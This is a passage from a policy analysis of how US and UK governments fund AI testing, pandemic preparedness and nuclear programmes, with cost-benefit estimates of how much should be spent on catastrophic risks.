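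Congress sometimes passes several spending bills as one law, which lets party leaders trade between them. The fiscal 2026 law that President Trump signed on 23 January contained the Energy and Water bill and the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Each still had its own House subcommittee chairman. The Labor and Health bill was in a different package, with the defence bill.

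The White House budget office is the only place where the same people see the funding requests for all three risks. The fiscal 2027 budget proposes more for CAISI and warheads and less for ASPR, so if any part of the American government has ranked the risks through its spending, it is probably this office.

The same subcommittee decides funding for both warheads and threat reduction, so separate committees can't explain the balance between them either. Its members chose that balance with both accounts in front of them. The House bill would raise weapons funding by 8 percent and cut nonproliferation funding by 12 percent.

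### A stopgap and a small office

Congress gave up on finishing its fiscal 2027 spending bills on time well before the year began. The Senate passed a stopgap by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Senate stopgap extends time for fiscal 2027 DOE, NNSA funding decisions*. The House had passed its own version but accepted the Senate's on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The President signed it the next day, and it runs to 11 December 2026.

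The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) directs agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" that the law permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* explains that such limits preserve Congress's freedom to decide full-year funding later.

The delay makes it harder for an office to grow. Over the 72 days the stopgap covers, CAISI's share of a $10 million annual budget is just under $2 million. Its share of the $27 million the President requested would be $5.3 million. If Congress extended the stopgap to 19 March, as House appropriators proposed on 8 December, and then granted the full $27 million, CAISI would have to spend $22.3 million in the last 195 days of the year, about four times the daily rate of the previous months. The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal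 2023, so few of the new staff would arrive before July.

NIST can carry unspent money into the next year, as it did after 2025. But appropriators notice when an agency does this, and the House committee cited NNSA's uncommitted weapons money when it gave the agency less than it requested.

Stopgaps hold back AI testing, but they protect pandemic preparedness programmes that the President wants to cut. ASPR's 2026 rate is $355.5 million a year higher than his request and includes the hospital grants he wants to end. Stopgaps make little difference to threat reduction, where the rate and the request are almost the same.

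The Senate committee's stopgap text makes exceptions that let some agencies spend faster. NNSA can do so on weapons work, to keep two projects at the Nevada test site from shutting down, save a power contract at Los Alamos and continue current studies. The Census Bureau can do so to prepare for the 2030 census, and the FBI to prepare for the 2028 Olympics. ASPR, threat reduction and CAISI have no exceptions. An agency has a strong case for an exception when it faces a fixed date or has a contract that would be costly to break, and a testing office usually has neither.

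On 23 November the White House sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in the next stopgap funding bill. The list covers 22 Pentagon programmes, including $5 billion for missile defence, and $70 million for the CDC to monitor biological threats and infectious diseases (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The reported highlights don't include AI testing.

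Hardly anyone expected full-year bills by the December deadline. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, predicted a stopgap until February or March. The measure of 8 December would complete only two of the twelve bills. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) says that it avoids a year-end omnibus, a single law combining the remaining bills. An omnibus would have been the easiest place to move money between those bills.

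### Last year's budget as the starting point

In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described why spending levels persist. A national budget is too large for anyone to review from scratch each year, so officials treat last year's sum, which he called the base, as settled and argue over a small increase or cut. This also reduces conflict, since nobody has to defend a whole programme every year. The theory is called incremental budgeting.

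Wildavsky, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster tested the idea in 1966 on the budgets of 56 American civilian agencies from 1947 to 1963. They assumed that an agency asks for a roughly constant percentage of what it got the year before, and that Congress grants a roughly constant share of the request. These rules fitted most of the agencies well.

Budget totals can hide large changes in individual programmes. In 1973 Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp found that programmes at the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of today's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), rose and fell sharply while the total stayed steady. The 2027 request for NNSA's nonproliferation account shows the same pattern, with the total rising 1 percent while one programme loses 26 percent and another gains 29 percent.

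The base is easy to see in the fiscal 2027 bills. The President requested no money for a NIST programme that advises small manufacturers, but the House bill gives it $175 million, the same as in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. He also asked to cut the National Science Foundation's $8.75 billion budget by 55 percent, but the Senate bill gives it $8.83 billion. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, finds the same pattern in most civilian research accounts.

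So the base limits cuts as well as growth, and a programme's later budget depends heavily on its starting size. CAISI started at $10 million. If Congress raised that by 5 percent a year, the budget would take about 44 years to reach IFP's $84 million.

Budgets sometimes change suddenly after long quiet periods. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from palaeontology. Subcommittees can handle many subjects at once because each looks after its own, while presidents and party leaders can attend to only a few. A programme's funding stays near its base until a crisis or a new way of seeing the problem brings it to the leaders' attention, and then years of neglected warnings can produce a large change all at once.

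Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared budgets in several Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009). If changes followed a bell curve with a typical size of 10 percent, a rise of 50 percent or more would happen about once in 3.5 million budgets. Real budgets have far more of these very large changes, and also more tiny ones, than a bell curve predicts. This pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems. In most countries, increases were more likely than cuts to be very large.

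Sudden crises may be part of the reason budgets change abruptly. But an earlier study by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen found that budgets changed more abruptly than American election results and news coverage did, which suggests that the budget process itself adds to the abruptness.

Spending on each of the three risks has jumped at least once. Congress created the Pentagon's threat reduction programme in 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for BioShield. Britain founded its AI taskforce with £100 million in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and has since planned a flat budget for AISI. The theory fits all of these jumps in hindsight, but it can't predict which risk will get the next one, or when. It also doesn't show that keeping spending steady between jumps is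 a mistake.

### Who would lose if the money moved

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each gain a little. Warhead production fits this pattern. It supports most of NNSA's roughly 60,000 contractor jobs, at a handful of sites whose representatives in Congress know what a cut would do to local jobs. Chuck Fleischmann, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee for NNSA's budget, represents Oak Ridge, where the Y-12 plant makes uranium parts for warheads. Senators from the states that host land-based missiles have a coalition to defend those missiles.

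Congress also requires NNSA by law to make at least 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030. An energy secretary who asked for much less money would have to explain how to meet that target. The law sets no comparable target for securing radioactive sources abroad.

ICAN counted $118 million of lobbying in the United States and France in 2023 by companies that make nuclear weapons. The total covers everything these companies lobby about, including conventional arms, so it shows how well connected they are but not how much they spent lobbying for nuclear weapons.

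A 2010 bargain is better evidence of influence. President Obama needed two thirds of the Senate to approve New START, and Republican senators led by Jon Kyl wanted more money for the weapons complex in return. The administration pledged about $85 billion over ten years. The treaty has since expired, and the weapons budget has kept growing.

Still, the weapons lobby doesn't get everything it wants. Fleischmann's subcommittee offered $5.4 billion less for weapons than the President requested. Many members believe in deterrence and would vote for warheads even if their state had no weapons factory. But some probably sought seats on the subcommittee because of local jobs, which makes it hard to tell conviction from interest.

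Threat reduction has also had a powerful lobby when it created jobs in one place. NNSA's nonproliferation account paid for a plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. The estimated cost grew to about $17 billion. The state's politicians, including Senator Lindsey Graham, fought for years to keep the project going, and NNSA cancelled it only in 2018. The agency then chose to convert the unfinished building into a factory for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, so construction work at the site continued after its nonproliferation purpose had ended.

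Pandemic preparedness also has organised supporters, but they don't always lobby for spending on pandemics. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget had gone on anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The company's persistent lobbying may help explain why the United States had so much anthrax vaccine in 2020 and so few masks. Hospitals are among the biggest lobbies in Washington, but they care most about what public insurance pays them and much less about a $240 million preparedness programme.

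AI testing has support almost everywhere, but no group relies on it for jobs. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including leading AI developers, asked Congress to establish CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in law. Congress still hasn't done so. When a warhead project stops, thousands of people in one congressional district lose their jobs, whereas if CAISI's budget stays at $10 million, the people it would have hired work elsewhere.

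### Risk rankings without a budget

Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register in the years before Covid-19, so Britain is a good test of whether a published ranking affects spending. The *Guardian* found in 2020 that the value of the government's emergency pandemic stockpile had fallen by about 40 percent, from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in March 2019. Cheaper or expired stock may explain part of the fall, but there is little sign that the ranking protected the stockpile's funding.

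In July 2020 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said it was astonished that ministers had not considered in advance how to deal with the economic effects of a national outbreak. The government had held a large pandemic exercise in 2016 but had not prepared support schemes for workers and businesses.

The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, said in its 2021 report on pandemic preparedness that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time equivalent staff to a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Preparing for this political deadline had displaced work on a pandemic, the risk at the top of the government's list. In a 2023 report on extreme weather, the auditors said the government had not defined how much resilience it wanted, so it could not make well-informed choices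 about where to spend.

In February 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found a similar gap in American biodefence. The departments carrying out the national biodefense strategy had not agreed on a clear process for making joint decisions, including decisions to move resources, or on who could enforce them, so each kept its own priorities. The Office of Management and Budget later counted biodefence spending, which improved the information but gave no one the power to move the money.

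The Netherlands does link spending to risk for floods. Dutch law sets a maximum probability of failure for each stretch of the main flood defences. The aim is that by 2050 nobody living behind them will face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. If engineers find a dike too weak, the government has a legal duty to strengthen it, and a separate fund of more than €1 billion a year pays for much of the work.

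The Dutch national risk analysis rates a pandemic and a flood from the sea as equally damaging, yet pandemic preparedness has no such law. In 2024 a new coalition planned to cut preparedness funding by €300 million a year from 2029. The difference arises partly because floods killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, and partly because flood protection is easier to measure. Engineers can test a dike against a standard, but there is no agreed equivalent for a country's readiness for an unknown virus, and a test for AI would be harder still to write.

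### Pay, hiring and vacant posts

An agency can't use a larger budget well if it can't hire. Americans usually blame the normal federal pay ceiling of about $195,000, which is far below what AI companies offer, but AISI's experience suggests that the ceiling alone doesn't explain CAISI's size. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff while advertising research posts at up to £145,000 (about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound), including a special allowance for technical staff. The comparison isn't exact, because AI companies pay less in London than in San Francisco. A stable institution with a clear purpose and access to the best models may matter as much as pay, and CAISI has had several leaders in a year.

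NNSA largely avoids federal pay limits because contractors run its laboratories and set their own pay, but it has trouble managing projects. The Government Accountability Office has had the Energy Department's contract management on its high-risk list since 1990. Congress has still kept raising the weapons budget because it wants the programmes.

Vacant leadership posts are more of a problem in health. The administration fired the CDC director in 2025, and an acting head runs ASPR. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the Food and Drug Administration also has an acting commissioner and that the White House has withdrawn its nominee. Acting heads can run an agency day to day, but they are usually less able to argue for its budget.

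### Which causes fit which risk

Organised interests and belief in deterrence best explain the division of nuclear money. The separation of committees explains very little of it, since one subcommittee sets both accounts. Even a convinced supporter of deterrence would have cut the South Carolina plant, yet it survived for years, so interests seem to matter apart from belief. But the House committee refused to fund the weapons request in full, which suggests that lobbying doesn't set the total.

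For pandemics, the best explanations are the ceiling on the Labor and Health bill and the influence of last year's sums. Meeting ASPR's estimate would mean taking billions from medical research or schools, and leaders have no reason to do that in an ordinary year. These causes explain why the budget doesn't grow, but not the proposed cut. The cut was the President's decision, and Congress's habit of starting from last year's sums has worked against it.

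CAISI's low budget is the closest of these cases to an accident. The sum is too small to strain the spending bill that funds it, no strong lobby opposes an increase, and almost everyone involved says it should be higher. An old figure, a late budget and the fact that nobody loses by waiting are enough to explain it. But that explanation becomes less convincing each year. The House Science Committee passed up a chance to state how much funding the work should get when Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment in June 2026.

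## How much cost-benefit analysis says governments should spend

A few economists and philosophers have estimated how much governments should spend on preventing catastrophes, using the cost-benefit test that regulators already apply to road safety and pollution. Most of their estimates are far above current budgets, but those for AI differ by a factor of hundreds.

### The value of a statistical life

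Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, which is different from what they would pay to save a particular person. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs, and European agencies mainly from surveys.

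The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Agencies don't always agree on how to calculate this value. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance, partly because it appeared to inflate benefits to justify new rules, and went back to a method closer to other agencies'.

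For example, if a disaster would kill all 330 million people in a country, a programme that lowers its chance by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth $3.3 trillion, roughly 1 percent of American GDP every year for a decade. This calculation leaves out everyone abroad and treats a life saved in ten years as equal to one saved today. If the disaster would kill half the population, the programme is worth half as much.

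### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risks Toby Ord estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are independent, the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes over the coming century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is a 1.85 percent chance in the next decade. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive then, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. Shulman and Thornley therefore put each American's chance of dying in one during that decade at about 1 percent.

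The nuclear part of the estimate assumes that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests worldwide, and some researchers doubt that the effect would be so severe. Leaving out nuclear war would lower the estimated risk for the century from 17 to about 13 percent.

Shulman and Thornley then add up what their programmes would cost the United States over ten years.

| Programme | Ten-year cost, $ billion |
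|---|---|
| President Biden's biodefence proposal, extended from five years to ten | 176.4 |
| National monitoring of water and sewage for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to 10 |
| AI safety and governance | up to 10 |
| Total | 319.6 |

To be cautious, they call this "less than $400 billion". The weakest step is their assumption that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, from 1.85 to 1.75 percent. They ask readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit today's evidence, and claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. That is a low bar, but they judge the package as a whole and give no estimate for any single programme.

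A cut of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays every cost immediately and gets every benefit ten years later, and they discount the benefits by 7 percent a year. That leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the cost.

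About 80 percent of the American years of life saved by averting a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even for someone who gives no weight to future people. If Americans were also willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, that would justify spending another $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild.

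Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic than 0.1. With that cut, the transport department's main 2021 value of $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the package is worth about $8 trillion, more than 20 times its cost. Under a stricter test from health economics, which values a year of healthy life at $100,000, the cautious version is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. The package isn't worth its cost to smaller countries acting alone. With the same cautious American values and Britain's 69 million people, the benefit is about $136 billion. Several countries could split the cost if they can stop one another from free riding.

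The case for the pandemic programmes alone is stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total, by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the programmes would cost. But the estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll is now above 1.2 million. The history of pandemics suggests a yearly risk of about 1 percent, so the programmes would have to prevent one such pandemic in five to achieve that reduction.

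### Jones's model of spending on AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only AI. Jones, a Stanford economist, compares it with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up about 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as high, so similar spending might make sense. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount for Covid-19.

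In his model, a society spends a share *s* of its income on making AI safer and consumes the rest. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The best share satisfies this equation:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side of the formula is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, and the best share to spend is a little under 1.8 percent of income.

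Effectiveness changes with the amount spent, so Jones also gives the risk a formula in which each dollar removes less than the one before. When spending is small, the solution is approximately:

*s* ≈ *φ* × *δ* × *V* − 1 / (*ξ* × *T*)

Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the part of it that spending could remove. *V* is the value of life after discounting, about 120 years of consumption. *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* is the length of the period in years. The first term is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. The second reduces that amount when spending is less effective.

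In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that half of it can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The approximation gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40 percent of GDP, which is too large for the approximation to hold. The exact answer is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
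| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove 10% of the risk | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 10% of the removable risk | 0 |

The best amount to spend is zero whenever *ξ* × *T* × *φ* × *δ* × *V* is below 1. That product is about 3 in the baseline, and it falls to 0.6 or less in each of the last three rows.

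Jones also ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random, still giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Leigh, in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, calls a figure above 8 percent the baseline, but that figure is the average of these runs. Gilson (2026), who wrote about the model for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

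The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per American. In the model, that lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even removing all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000. The error seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. With that corrected, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. That dollar would break even if the risk over the decade were about 2.5 percent. In a large survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but those estimates weren't limited to the next ten years.

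Jones's simpler argument holds up better. Someone whose life is valued at $10 million by the usual method would pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,600, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. So the usual method can justify spending 1 percent of GDP without counting benefits to future generations, if the spending lowers the risk by nearly as much as Shulman and Thornley expect from a package costing an eighth as much.

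### Biosecurity and nuclear threat reduction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculated the cost of each year of life saved by protecting against biological attacks. They started from a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. They put the cost of a century of this protection at $250 billion. They assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medicine.

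They had no record of human extinctions to work from, so they estimated the risk in three ways.

| Source of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per year of life, counting future generations | Cost per year of life, future discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
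| Extrapolation from past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries usually accept health spending that costs less than $100,000 per year of healthy life. All three estimates fall well below that threshold if future generations are counted in full. If the future is discounted, only the survey estimate does, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call the survey answers subjective and probably unreliable. Leigh cites their paper as evidence that the case for spending stays substantial after steep discounting, but only the survey estimate supports that claim. The other two may understate the risk, because they rely on past data and biological weapons may become much easier to make.

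Nuclear measures are harder to assess, partly because preventing terrorism and preventing war are different jobs. Most of the $2.4 billion in NNSA's fiscal 2026 threat reduction account goes toward threats from terrorists and from states that don't yet have nuclear weapons. If a terrorist bomb killed 100,000 Americans, the loss would be $1 trillion at $10 million a life. The whole account would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by about 0.24 percentage points, which would be a large effect if the chance is only 1 percent to begin with.

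Shulman and Thornley cite an average of expert and forecaster estimates that puts the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent a year. If such a war killed half of all Americans, the proposed nuclear measures, at $1 billion a year, would have to remove only about one part in 6,000 of that risk to justify their cost. By this reckoning, the measures against war are much easier to justify than the larger programme against terrorism. But Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about what these measures would do.

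### Guessing the probabilities

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, criticises the survey evidence on AI. He points out that people's estimates of small probabilities are biased and depend on the wording of the question. He also quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction framed the best-known survey. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates shouldn't guide policy at all.

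Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that uncertainty about a risk is no reason to worry less about it. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that a risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is one in a thousand. The average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure the official thinks most likely. A sceptic can answer that the higher estimate accounts for 99 percent of that average, so whoever holds the most extreme view ends up setting the budget. The argument for preparing for another Covid-19 largely avoids this dispute, because it relies on how often such pandemics have happened.

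Poor probability estimates can't fully explain why governments spend so little, though. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an asteroid strike fairly well, and in 2022 NASA showed that it could push an asteroid off course. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) calculates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion to halve the tiny risk of a strike. That is roughly $0.75 million for each American life saved on average, a tenth of the value that Jones's benchmark implies.

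Chevalier offers two explanations. People may care less about extinction than about the sum of the individual deaths, in which case every figure here that multiplies deaths by $10 million is too high. Or they may be unable to judge whether spending on a very unlikely disaster is enough. A 2023 Pew survey fits the second explanation better, since only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA shouldn't defend against asteroids.

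### What the next dollar buys

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce risk by more than twenty times as much, although their estimate covers three risks. Officials can still calculate the smallest risk reduction that would justify a programme's cost. The next table does this for the illustration's 330 million people, valuing each life at $10 million, without discounting.

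| Spending over ten years | Cost | Smallest worthwhile cut in the chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's full plan for CAISI | $840 million | 1 in 3.9 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI measures | $10 billion | 1 in 330,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures | $300 billion | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 percent of GDP | $3.1 trillion | 1 in 1,100 |

A sceptic who thinks CAISI's tests have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing such a disaster should still support IFP's plan. But the same reasoning would justify almost any cheap programme with a plausible link to extinction, so it doesn't help Congress decide which one to fund first.

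Each additional dollar also reduces risk by less as spending rises. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either one alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point. A package can therefore be worth its total cost even when the last few billion dollars are not worth spending.

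For AI, the uncertainty may be too large for any budget to resolve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, without new safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months of a lab's entire computing power, the work takes about 17 months, and the regulator has 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises, however the lab divides its computing power.

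### Programmes that may raise the risk

Some research meant to protect people could start a pandemic. Scientists have made flu viruses more transmissible in the laboratory, and such a virus could escape. A 2015 risk assessment cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of American research starts a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. If that pandemic cost the United States as much as Covid-19, the expected loss would be $0.3 billion to $16 billion a year. The higher figure is more than four times ASPR's budget.

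Efforts to make AI safer could likewise do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) noted that many people working on AI safety accuse others in the field of making the danger worse. In Gan's model, existing AI systems pose a danger every month they are in use, and each step to a stronger system adds more. Slowing development adds months of exposure without removing any steps, so it could increase the total danger, and it helps only if researchers use the time to make the systems safer.

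The break-even table assumes that the programme reduces the risk, so it does not help when the programme might raise it. A measure that is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount is not worth paying for. This objection is weak against masks and hospital beds but much stronger against changes in nuclear posture. For nuclear risk, Shulman and Thornley answer that everyone can at least agree on paying for more investigation.

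### How much agencies can absorb

Jones's model lets society spend any share of GDP from the first year, but real agencies need time to hire people and sign contracts. In fiscal 2025 NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted. One percent of GDP is about 3,700 times what IFP thinks CAISI could use in a year. This objection applies less to Shulman and Thornley because they costed specific programmes, though these would still need staff.

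Money could also go to universities and companies, and Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie want governments to study these risks further first, so that they don't commit large sums on unreliable evidence. They also suggest small trials of protections that a government could expand quickly, such as paying power or sanitation workers who avoid catching flu for a year.

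An agency's capacity also depends on what governments ask it to do. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent body for chemical weapons, which has inspectors, had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts.
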